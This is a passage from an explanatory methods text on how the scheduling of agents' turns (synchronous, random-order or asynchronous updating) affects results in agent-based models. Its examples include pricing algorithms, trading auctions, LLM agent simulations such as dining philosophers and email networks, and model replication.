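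If every agent in this model updates faster while the number of games per unit of time stays the same, agents play fewer games between revisions. Faster updating therefore changes what they learn from as well as speeding up the simulation. The model doesn't test a mixture of fast and slow agents, because all its agents have the same ratio of games to revisions.

### Who has the most reason to move?

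An agent's speed may also depend on its situation. Someone who is doing badly may reconsider sooner than someone who is comfortable. In *On Incentives and Updating in Agent Based Models*, Page (1997) introduced *incentive-based asynchronous updating*, in which incentives determine the order of turns. Compared with a random order, this changed both the path the models took and their end states. The Game of Life became much more sensitive to its starting state, and a model of conformity on a grid ended differently.

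When Duffy and Janssen's L-shaped group of three cooperators was updated in random order, it had an equal chance of growing into a stable cross or dying out, depending on which agent moved first. The outcome changes if the first to move is always the agent with the largest gap between its own score and the score of the neighbour it would copy. A cooperator at the end of the L scores 1 and would copy a defector that scores 2b, a gap of 2b − 1. A defector that touches only the corner scores b and would copy the corner cooperator, which scores 2, a gap of 2 − b. The first gap is larger whenever b is above 1, so an end cooperator moves first and the group always dies out.

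Both versions update one agent at a time, so comparing only synchronous updating with random turns would not reveal this effect. A modeller who thinks dissatisfied agents act sooner needs to test that assumption separately.

The spread of waiting times may also affect the results. Feng, Pi and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents who switch at random between a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game and a stag hunt in *An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (2025). The agents prefer to imitate neighbours with good reputations but sometimes copy a lower scorer. In some runs, agents revised their strategies at fixed intervals of 0.5, 1 or 5 units of time. In others, the waits followed an exponential distribution or a power law, under which most waits are short but a few are extremely long.

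Cooperation was higher with random waits than with fixed ones. On a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long-distance ones, every agent eventually cooperated. On a grid, some defectors survived, and exponential waits led to more cooperation than power-law waits.

But the agents with fixed intervals also updated synchronously, so the comparison changed both the distribution of waiting times and whether agents moved together. The higher cooperation may come from agents no longer moving together, as Grilo and Correia found for other rules that let agents copy lower scorers. A fairer comparison would give each agent the same fixed interval but a different starting time. The difference between exponential and power-law waits on the grid is better evidence that the distribution matters, since agents don't all move together under either scheme.

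### Shops with different clocks

Online shops are a real-world example of unequal update rates. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers changed prices at regular times, but some did so much more often than others.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price for the same product, compared with A |
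|---|---|---|
| A | at any hour | – |
| B | at any hour | 7% higher |
| C | once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A made 13% more price changes to that product than it normally would, and B made 34% more. Brown and MacKay compared these periods with weeks when D could have changed the price but didn't, which makes it less likely that all the shops were just responding to the same news.

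Economists usually model price competition as simultaneous, but a faster firm can answer its rival's price long before the rival can respond. A small example shows why this might raise prices. Two retailers have no costs, and each sells 84 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. For any given r, a retailer earns the most by charging 42 + r/4.

| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
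|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 56 | 56 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| One firm can always respond | 60 | 57 | 3,150 | 3,249 |

The slow firm knows that if it cuts its price, its rival will cut too, and if it raises its price, its rival will follow part of the way. So it has less to gain from a low price. Both firms earn more, customers pay more, and the fast firm charges less than the slow one, as in the data. Neither firm would want to match the other's speed, because both would then go back to earning 3,136. Brown and MacKay similarly prove that firms free to choose how often they set prices end up choosing different frequencies.

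Using a model fitted to the five retailers, they estimate that the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with simultaneous pricing. These figures depend on the model being right. The price gaps are weaker evidence, because with only five retailers, speed could easily coincide with other differences, such as brand or marketing strategy. The gaps are also much larger than the estimated effect of the technology.

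Evidence from German petrol stations suggests a different mechanism. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that where two stations competed, prices rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. If a difference in speed were enough, prices should also have risen where only one station adopted an algorithm. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations may have colluded, or that each had committed to a rule for responding to the other. In their theory, equally fast firms can also keep prices high if their algorithms respond to each other's prices.

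All of this can happen without an agreement between the firms. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat this as a form of harm distinct from collusion, and MacKay and Brown made the same point in a letter to the British competition regulator.

Faster updating also lets a mistake grow larger before someone notices it. Brown and MacKay describe an Amazon seller that set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, reaching that price takes about 52 rounds, which is more than seven weeks if the sellers update daily but a little over two days if they update hourly.

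### Learning to keep prices high

The firms in Brown and MacKay's model know how their rivals will respond. Other economists have studied algorithms that must learn this by trial and error, and have disagreed about whether the algorithms should move simultaneously or in turn.

The simulations mostly use *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, then adjusts the estimate for the price it charged.

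In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs set their prices simultaneously. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, but somewhat below the monopoly price. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had instructed the programs to do this, and they could not communicate.

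Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, made two programs take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing algorithms are very unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. With only a few possible prices, the programs often settled on high ones, again supported by the threat of punishment. With more possible prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level.

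Klein's reason for having firms take turns resembles Huberman and Glance's objection to a global clock. Calvano and colleagues object to alternation because it commits each firm to its price for two periods, although software can change prices very quickly. They add that this commitment may make coordination easier. So strict alternation is no more neutral than simultaneous pricing.

The order of moves also affects how much information the programs need to store. When they take turns, a rival's last price is still in force, so a program can punish a price cut by responding to the current price. When they move together, last period's prices no longer affect profits, so the programs have to keep a record of them to punish a cut.

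Siegieda (2026) presents Klein's study as an extension of Calvano and colleagues' result to sequential pricing. The two studies show that high prices can arise under either simultaneous or sequential pricing. But they used different demand models, so they can't show how much the schedule changes the price level. Klein's two programs also update at the same rate, so his study doesn't show what happens when one learns or reprices faster than the other.

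Update rates also determine whether the learning is fast enough to matter. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. Learning for 500,000 rounds would take almost a year with one price change a minute, 57 years with one an hour, and about 1,370 years with one a day. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Readers can easily miss this problem when a simulation's results are given only in rounds.

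The word "asynchronous" has another meaning in this literature. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (2021), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes use it to describe how an algorithm learns. An asynchronous learner that charges $8 revises its estimate only for $8. A synchronous learner also works out what it would have earned at $7 or $9 and revises those estimates. When the algorithms ignored future profits, synchronous learning led to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to a monopolist's.

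All the firms in that study set their prices at the same time, whichever way they learned, so the study can't show whether taking turns raises prices. Klein's programs and those of Calvano and colleagues are both asynchronous learners, meaning they revise one estimate at a time, but only Klein's take turns setting prices.

### Trading races and batch auctions

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so being slightly faster can decide who gets a trade. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that this rule is a flaw in the market's design.

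One example involves two investments that follow the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price in Chicago jumps, offers to sell the fund at the old price are briefly too cheap. The firm that made such an offer rushes to cancel it, while other firms rush to accept it. If ten firms are equally fast, the one that made the offer has a one in ten chance of cancelling it in time. To cover its losses when it fails, it has to give ordinary investors worse prices.

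The race continues as firms get faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had to spend more and more on speed to earn the same profits.

They propose *frequent batch auctions* instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and process them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which is a thousandth of the time. If several firms reacted before the interval ended, the one offering the best price would win, not the first to arrive.

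A batch auction works much like the temporary store in a synchronous program. Traders send their orders at different moments, but the exchange holds them and then applies them all at once. Synchronous clearing is a core assumption in a model of such a market because the exchange's rules require it. The usual model of a continuous market, which processes one order at a time, also represents a rule that somebody chose.

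A schedule can therefore be a policy choice as well as a modelling choice, and a simulation that compares schedules can help to evaluate it. In the example above, a rule that made both retailers set their prices at the same moment, and hold them until the next round, would lower prices from 60 and 57 to 56 if the retailers treat each round as a separate competition. But Calvano and colleagues' programs also set their prices simultaneously, and over many rounds they learned to keep them high.

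## Do simulations of LLM agents depend on how they schedule turns?

The agents described so far follow rules that a modeller can write down in a few lines. In an *LLM agent*, a large language model makes the decisions. The program describes the situation in words, the model replies with a choice or a message, and the program carries it out. Researchers use groups of such agents to simulate towns, markets and social media. The modeller still has to choose when the program prompts each agent, and in some experiments this choice changed the outcome a great deal. But most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the number of turns, so their results are harder to attribute to scheduling than those from rule-based models.

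### How platforms decide who acts next

Concordia, a platform from Google DeepMind, borrows the idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games. The game master is a program that gives each agent its observations, prompts it for an action, and uses a language model to determine the result. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced the platform, explains that the game master goes through the agents in a random order at each step. The modeller chooses whether the clock advances after every agent or only after all of them. In the second case, all the actions carry the same time, but an agent late in the order can still respond to what earlier agents did, so this is a form of random-order updating.

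*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a later version that lets modellers choose between simultaneous, sequential and fully asynchronous play. It suggests simultaneous play for markets where traders submit orders together, sequential play for conversation and fully asynchronous play for social media. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting template, has adopted these three labels.

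Two other papers describe the timing of several well-known simulations. *ScaleSim* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is about running large simulations efficiently, and *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about simulated email.

| How the program decides who acts | Example |
|---|---|
| It wakes all agents at fixed intervals | AgentSociety, a simulated society |
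| It draws times from the hours when each agent was active in the past | OASIS, a simulated social media site |
| Agents plan their own day, but meeting someone can prompt a new decision | Generative Agents, a simulated town |
| An agent acts when a message reaches it through the network | Simulations of how information spreads |

Even when a simulation activates every agent, they may not all decide at once. When Pan and colleagues measured AgentSociety, only a small fraction of agents were calling the language model at any moment, because the rest were still carrying out earlier decisions.

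In some simulations, the language model determines how often agents act as well as what they do. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each agent first logs in at a random time, and every response it gives includes the time of its next visit. The resulting update rates may not resemble real people's.

Fixed rounds are sometimes the right choice. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) puts LLM agents into a networked prisoner's dilemma and copies the rounds of an earlier experiment with people. The study depends on these rounds because it compares the agents with those people. In other studies, fixed rounds would remove the behaviour of interest. *Time to Talk* (2025) adds an LLM agent to games of Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the secret mafia members among them. The agent decides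 when to speak as well as what to say. Players who talked too much were more likely to be voted out. This couldn't happen if everyone had one message per round.

### When speed sets the schedule

Most of an LLM simulation's running time is spent waiting for the model to reply, so developers try to send many requests at once. This can unintentionally change the update scheme.

Concordia has an option to run the agents' turns concurrently. Its developers write that this greatly speeds up the simulation but "often leads to inconsistencies", and warn that people use it at their own risk. The warning includes no measurements of how the option affects results.

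*MobileCity* (2025), a simulator of city life, buffers agents' requests until a set number have accumulated, then sends them to the model together. Because each request already contains the agent's view of its surroundings, agents in the same batch can't respond to one another's decisions, much as if they were updating synchronously. A batch of one would amount to updating one agent at a time, and a batch containing the whole population would be close to full synchrony.

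Suppose a developer raises the batch size from 10 to 200 to make better use of the hardware. In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers choosing between two roads, if each batch is a random sample of drivers, this is like raising the share who reconsider together from 1% to 20%. In the long run, the number of cars on each road would alternate between about 556 and 444, instead of about 503 and 497. Someone comparing the two runs might look for the cause in the drivers' prompts, although the developer changed only a performance setting.

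Response times can also affect the order of events. If two agents decide to book the last free table and the program applies replies as they arrive, the agent whose reply arrives first gets the table, perhaps only because it had a shorter prompt or a faster model.

Some software runs agents out of order to speed up the simulation. According to Pan and colleagues, one such system, AI Metropolis, assumes that the actions agents are carrying out don't affect what the model generates next, which is untrue of many simulations. When the assumption holds, as with agents who never influence one another, the order doesn't affect the results.

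### Five philosophers and five forks

The most direct comparison of simultaneous and sequential moves uses the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left and refuses to let go, nobody can ever eat, which is called a deadlock.

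In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave each seat to a copy of the same model. At each turn, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes per model, each up to 30 steps long, and included a player that chose at random.

| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential | Meals per step, simultaneous | Meals per step, sequential |
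|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice, so if the five philosophers move simultaneously, they can easily end up holding one fork each. This can also happen when they take turns, if each picks up its left fork. But the last philosopher to move can see that its other fork is taken, and if it waits, a neighbour can pick up a second fork and eat.

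The fall from 90% to 0% for Gemini is far too large to be chance, but the comparison may not have given agents equal numbers of turns. The paper says in one place that all five philosophers act in order within each step of the sequential version, and in another that only one acts per step, which would give each philosopher 6 turns per episode instead of 30. The random player's meals per step fell to about a sixth, which suggests the second reading.

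Fewer turns can't fully explain the absence of deadlocks, since a deadlock requires only one turn per philosopher. But with fewer turns, a 0% deadlock rate is a poor measure of success. Gemini's philosophers ate fewer meals when they took turns than when they moved simultaneously, even though moving simultaneously led to deadlock in nine out of ten episodes.

Taking turns didn't help Claude Opus 4.5. In sequential episodes that deadlocked, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini. Its failures were mostly long standoffs in which some philosophers held a fork and nobody gave one up.

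Other changes affected deadlock as much as the schedule did. With simultaneous moves, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 0% when agents had three rounds of discussion before each move, but was still 87% with one round. It fell to 10% with ten philosophers instead of five. It was also 0% when the prompt told agents to wait a turn or two at random before taking a fork. The program still asked all the agents for a move at once, but they no longer all acted at once, much as under partial synchrony.

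In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave each philosopher one turn per round in a newly shuffled order. With five philosophers and five rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Asynchronous updating was therefore not enough to prevent deadlock. The study used only this schedule, and its models and prompts differed from those in the earlier work, so it can't show whether shuffling the order is better or worse than keeping it fixed.

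### Conversations and changes of mind

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran more than 10,000 group discussions, mostly among 32 agents. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem or decided whether to agree with a political statement. In each of eight rounds, all the agents simultaneously read their neighbours' latest messages, reconsidered their answers and wrote new messages. The program labelled some connections between agents friendly and others unfriendly.

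Discussion usually made groups more accurate at maths. On political statements, it moved groups to the right for three of the four models. With one of them, Gemma, the share of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96%.

In most settings, the most common type of agent never changed sides, and the next most common changed sides at least three times. The synchronous rounds may have caused some of this switching. Influence in these networks is mutual, and El and colleagues model it with an energy function like the one for Hopfield networks. They note that such systems can oscillate under synchronous updating. But LLM agents also give varying answers to the same prompt, which could make them switch sides under any schedule.

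El and colleagues reran their simulation asynchronously with one model, GPT-4o-mini, which could have helped to distinguish between these explanations. They describe the results as similar, but their table shows only how well a fitted equation predicted agents' opinions, not how often agents switched back and forth, whether groups became more accurate or whether groups drifted to the right.

Even the predictions are not clearly similar. The table compares the best equation with a forecast that nobody ever changes their mind, on the same questions the researchers used to fit the equation.

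| | Best equation | Nobody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Political, synchronous | 80.0% | 73.2% |
| Political, asynchronous | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Maths, synchronous | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| Maths, asynchronous | 65.3% | 64.3% |

Under asynchronous updating, the equation was hardly better than assuming that nothing happens. One likely reason is that agents had only about four turns each instead of eight. When turns are assigned at random and average four per agent, about 24% of agents get fewer than three, so they could not change sides three times.

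Agents in the rerun also relied on some out-of-date information. At each turn, an agent sent its current answer to its neighbours before reconsidering it, so they didn't learn of any change until the agent's next turn, on average two time steps later. Delayed scores restored cooperation in Huberman and Glance's asynchronous model, so this delay might also preserve some effects of synchronous updating. A fairer test would match the number of turns and send each new answer immediately.

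Out-of-date messages are a known problem when agents talk simultaneously. They can lead to contradictory or redundant replies, according to *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of LLM agents that work together. Speaking in turn can give some speakers an advantage, and *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) criticises it for restricting the flow of information. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) randomises who speaks first in each discussion but keeps the order fixed within a round, and acknowledges that some effects of sequence may remain.

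### When should an agent check its email?

Miao and colleagues tested several ways of activating agents against records of real behaviour. Their main data were 34,000 emails among 149 people at the energy company Enron and 165,000 among 1,104 people at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Each simulated agent had a persona and a history of past emails. When activated, it could reply, start a new conversation or do nothing.

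Without outside events, the agents gradually stopped writing to one another. The researchers prevented this by having about 10% of the accounts send their real historical messages. They then tested four ways of deciding when the other agents should act:

- The program activates everyone at fixed intervals, three hours apart in the study's basic setup.
- The language model chooses when each agent will next check its mailbox.
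- The program draws times from the hours of the day when that person used to be active.
- A *Hawkes process* determines the times. This is a random clock that speeds up after each event and then gradually slows down again.

The rate of agent i's Hawkes clock is:

```
rate = base rate for this hour and weekday
       + sum over agent i's past events of [ a · β · e^(−β · time since event) ]
```

Here a is the average number of further events that each event directly sets off, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. If a is 0.5, one event leads on average to half an event, which leads to a quarter, and so on, so the agent is twice as active as it would be at its base rate alone. This produces bursts of activity, as when someone answers several emails in a row.

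The table shows four of the errors that Miao and colleagues measured. Lower values are better, but the columns use different scales. The Hawkes figures match the study's separate Enron results, so the comparison probably covers only Enron.

| Activation method | Daily rhythm | Weekend drop | Number of contacts | Two-way links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
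| Chosen by the model | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Past hours of activity | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Hawkes process | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The activation method affected both who wrote to whom and when. About 30% of links in the real Enron network run in both directions, so the fixed schedule's error of 0.31 is about as large as the true share.

Part of the reason is that fixed intervals give agents far too many chances to write. Waking 149 agents every three hours creates 8,344 opportunities a week, while the real network had a median of 127 emails a week. To match it, agents would have to do nothing at about 98% of these opportunities, but Miao and colleagues found that LLM agents tend to respond too readily. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of when turns happen from the effect of how many there are. A fixed schedule with fewer turns might close part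 of the gap, although Miao and colleagues report that their basic setup gave similar results with intervals of one and five hours.

The Hawkes process had an advantage on some measures because the researchers fitted it to the same people's earlier emails, including their daily and weekly rhythms. On the Enron data, a Hawkes process with no LLM agents had lower errors than the combined system on all four measures in the table. The combined system was better at reproducing short exchanges, such as patterns of three emails within a day. This suggests that realistic timing accounted for much of the improvement in the overall network, while the language model contributed more to who responded to whom.

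The study tests activation methods that AgentSociety, OASIS and Generative Agents use, but it tests them on email. It doesn't show whether the published findings from those platforms would hold under a different schedule.

### Same traders, different rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) changed the rules of a small market while keeping the agents and payoffs the same. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The largest possible total gain from trade was 120. Chupilkin tested four models under five sets of rules, with ten markets of five periods in each case.

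| Rules | How agents act | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit secret bids or asking prices, and the program matches them | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | One at a time in random order, agents accept an existing offer, post their own or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | Sellers post prices, then buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | Buyers post prices, then sellers choose | 66.2% |
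| Bargaining in pairs | The program pairs buyers with sellers at random, and each makes one proposal | 56.4% |

The markets in the first two rows differ in who does the matching as well as in whether moves are simultaneous or sequential. In a call market, the program pairs the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, while traders in a continuous auction have to find good trades themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simultaneous moves are better than sequential ones.

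The last row shows that rules other than timing can matter a lot. Like the call market, bargaining in pairs doesn't involve a sequence of turns, yet it did much worse, partly because the pairing is random. If everyone proposed their true value or cost, each buyer would have a one in four chance of meeting each seller, and the expected gain would be 101.25, or about 84% of the maximum, compared with 100% for a call market with the same bids.

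The two posted-price markets come closer to changing only the order of turns, since they differ in which side moves first. Total gains were nearly the same in both, but buyers received 84% of them when sellers moved first and 14% when buyers moved first. The side that moves first also sets the price, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moving first from the effect of setting the price.

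The direction of the effect also varied by model. Moving from the call market to the continuous auction, which changed both timing and matching, lowered Gemini's share of possible gains from 100% to 35% but raised Claude Sonnet's from 64% to 81%. To isolate timing, a researcher could keep the call market's matching rule but let traders submit bids one at a time, with each seeing the earlier bids.

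### Acting on an old view of the world

All the schemes in the first section treat an agent's turn as a single event. In reality, an agent observes the world, thinks and then acts, and other agents may act in the meantime. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a simulation leaves out the time between these steps.

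They used *belief-desire-intention* agents. These are not LLM agents but programs with stored beliefs, goals and plans. Each repeats a control loop in which it senses its surroundings, deliberates and acts. The researchers simulated a leader drone flying in a circle and 16 followers trying to keep an evenly spaced ring around it. They ran the same control program in three ways:

- All agents complete one loop per second, always in the same order.
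- Each agent has its own timing, but nothing can interrupt its loop.
- Each agent has its own timing, and others can act between its sensing, deliberating and acting.

The third version is the most realistic for drones that run independently. Baiardi and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times and measured how far the followers were from their ideal positions.

The drones held their formation in the first version, and also in the second if their loops all ran at exactly the same frequency. In the third version, the formation fell apart at one loop per second, even without any variation in frequency, but held at two loops per second. When the frequencies varied moderately, one loop per second was too slow in the second version as well.

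A developer who had tested only the first version would have concluded that the program worked. Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same code on a desktop computer, with a separate thread for each agent and the operating system scheduling the threads. The errors resembled those in the third version and did not settle towards zero. This test used simulated positions, not physical drones, and the researchers had deliberately written a simple control program that relied on the agents staying synchronized. It therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in a carefully designed system.

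The same gap exists for LLM agents, which may take several seconds to decide what to do. Many simulations stop the clock while the model replies, so nothing changes between the agent's last observation and its action. When an agent is deployed, another agent may withdraw an offer before it can accept, or change a shared file before it can make its edit.

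## How can a modeller tell whether a result depends on the schedule?

Baiardi and colleagues exposed the weakness in their drone program by running it unchanged under three schedules. Most agent-based models allow the same kind of test. The main danger is accidentally changing the number of turns, the age of the agents' information or the length of the run along with the schedule.

### A test in seven steps

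1. Write down the schedule, working from the code and not from memory. For each process, note which agents carry it out, in what order, what it changes and when other agents can see the change. Check the software's default order too.

2. Choose the outcome to measure, and decide how large a difference would change the study's conclusion. Then give agents the same average number of turns under every scheme, using the conversions in the first section, and have the program count the turns that each agent actually takes.

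3. Sweep the synchrony rate, α, from 1 down to about 0.1, and finish with random sequential updating. Put the values close together near 1 (for example 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9), because outcomes can change abruptly there. Where two neighbouring values give different outcomes, try values in between. Grilo and Correia's sensitivity measure can condense the sweep into one number.

4. Compare fixed-order, random-order and random sequential updating. Use several fixed orders, since any one of them may happen to favour the agents that matter. If a turn has several parts, such as moving, trading and breeding, change the order of the parts as well. Also try letting each agent complete all its parts before the next agent starts.

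5. Vary update rates and information delays, one at a time. To make half the agents twice as fast as the rest without changing the average, give the fast ones a rate of 4/3 and the slow ones 2/3. Assign the high rates at random first, then to agents who differ in some relevant way, such as those with the most neighbours. For delays, leave the order of turns alone but show agents the world as it was one, two or five generations earlier.

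6. Repeat the main comparisons with another strategy rule and another level of noise. In the prisoner's dilemma, asynchronous updating tended to hurt cooperators under strict imitation and help them under noisy imitation, so a test with only one rule may not even get the direction right for the others. Testing every combination is expensive. Six schemes, three strategy rules and three noise levels make 54 combinations, or 10,800 runs at 200 runs each. A cheaper plan is to run a few of each, then concentrate on the combinations where the schedules seem to disagree and those on which the conclusion rests.

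7. Run enough random seeds to separate an effect of the schedule from chance. As a check, run one schedule twice with two different sets of seeds. Only chance can make those two batches differ, so a real schedule effect should be clearly larger than the gap between them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Thirty boats fish the same lake. When its turn comes, a boat reads the current stock of fish, takes a full catch if the stock is above a safety limit, and otherwise stays in port. The fish regrow by a random amount each generation. The lake counts as collapsed if it runs out of fish at any point in the first 100 generations.

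Suppose the original study used synchronous updating and reported that most lakes collapse. A second modeller simulates the same boats 200 times under each of four schedules, keeping the average number of turns per boat the same.

| Schedule (invented data) | Collapsed runs | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 124 of 200 | 62% | 55% to 68% |
| Partial synchrony, α = 0.5 | 86 of 200 | 43% | 36% to 50% |
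| Random order | 58 of 200 | 29% | 23% to 36% |
| Random sequential | 66 of 200 | 33% | 27% to 40% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true frequency in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. To compare two schedules, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between them than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. If p and q are the two collapse frequencies and n is the number of runs under each schedule, the interval is approximately:

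```
(p − q) ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )
```

Collapse is 29 percentage points more common under synchronous than under random sequential updating, with a confidence interval from 20 to 38 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With only 20 runs of each, the modeller might have seen 12 collapses under synchronous updating and 7 under random sequential, a gap of 25 points with an interval from −5 to 55. Because that interval includes zero, those runs would not have shown whether the schedule affects collapse.

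The two random schemes differ by 4 points, with an interval from −5 to 13. The data are compatible with a gap of 13 points, so it would be wrong to report that the schemes give the same result. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 660 runs of each scheme. This is why the modeller decides in the second step how large a difference would matter. If 13 points would not change the conclusion, 200 runs are enough.

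The claim that most lakes collapse therefore holds only under synchronous updating, while the weaker claim that this way of fishing can empty a lake holds under all four schedules. A likely reason is that every boat in a synchronous step sees the same healthy stock and takes a full catch, even though the catches of half the boats could be enough to bring the stock down to the limit.

One more experiment can test this explanation. The modeller returns to random sequential updating but lets the boats see only the previous generation's stock. Suppose 118 of 200 lakes collapse, or 59%, with an interval from 52% to 66%. Old information alone is then enough to produce a collapse rate close to the synchronous one. The modeller can now find out how often real fish stocks are counted, rather than whether boats leave port together, which they probably don't. If boats rely on a yearly count, the original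 headline result may be about right, but because the boats use old information rather than because they move at the same time.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

A modeller can vary only the ordering assumptions they have noticed. Independent reimplementation, in which someone else writes the program again from its description, can reveal the others. If the two programs give different results, the description left a choice open or at least one program contains a mistake.

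*Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) gives an unusually frank account of replicating a model by Axelrod and Hammond. The model has agents of four colours on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent has one strategy for neighbours of its own colour and another for everyone else, and an ethnocentric agent helps only its own colour. In each step an immigrant arrives, neighbours interact, agents may reproduce into an empty cell beside them, and each agent has a 10% chance of dying. An agent starts the step with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers this by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. In the original, 76% of agents ended up ethnocentric.

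Wilensky's first version produced fewer ethnocentric agents and more cooperation than Axelrod and Hammond's model. Rand first suspected the interactions, because Axelrod and Hammond's agents gave help one after another, while each pair in Wilensky's version acted at once. This difference didn't matter, because an agent's chance of reproducing is a sum of gains and losses, which is the same in any order, and no agent acts on the total until all the interactions are over.

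The next suspect was the measurement. A student comparing the programs had counted altruistic agents where she meant to count cooperative actions. Correcting this did not close the gap, and two differences in ordering remained:

- Axelrod and Hammond's agents interacted before they reproduced. In the replication they reproduced and died first, so new immigrants had no chance to gain from help before their first opportunity to reproduce. Experiments confirmed that this made the population smaller, and Wilensky and Rand reasoned that chance therefore had more influence on the results.
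- Axelrod and Hammond shuffled the agents before reproduction. The replication kept one arbitrary order for the whole run, so the same agents always had first choice of the scarce empty cells.

The table shows averages over ten runs, before and after Wilensky and Rand removed both differences.

| Measure | Original | Replication, before | Replication, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 67.8% | 74.7% |
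| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 87.0% | 88.7% |

Ethnocentric agents were a clear majority in every version, so the two ordering choices affected the exact percentages but not the original conclusion. Cooperation still differed significantly at the end, and Wilensky and Rand left that difference for future work. Ten runs are also too few to establish a close match. A calculation like the one in the lake example shows that the final versions could still differ by nearly 5 percentage points in their share of ethnocentric agents.

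In this case the unnoticed assumptions were in the replication. The description that Wilensky and Rand quote gives the order of the stages and mentions a random order for reproduction, but Wilensky had written the first version of the replication during a conference talk. A mismatch in results therefore shows only that two programs differ. To learn whether the cause is an error or an artifact, in the sense of Galán and colleagues, a modeller has to remove the differences between the programs one at a time and see which change makes the results agree. Axtell and colleagues did this when they gave Sugarscape the activation scheme of Axelrod's culture model, which removed most of the mismatch.

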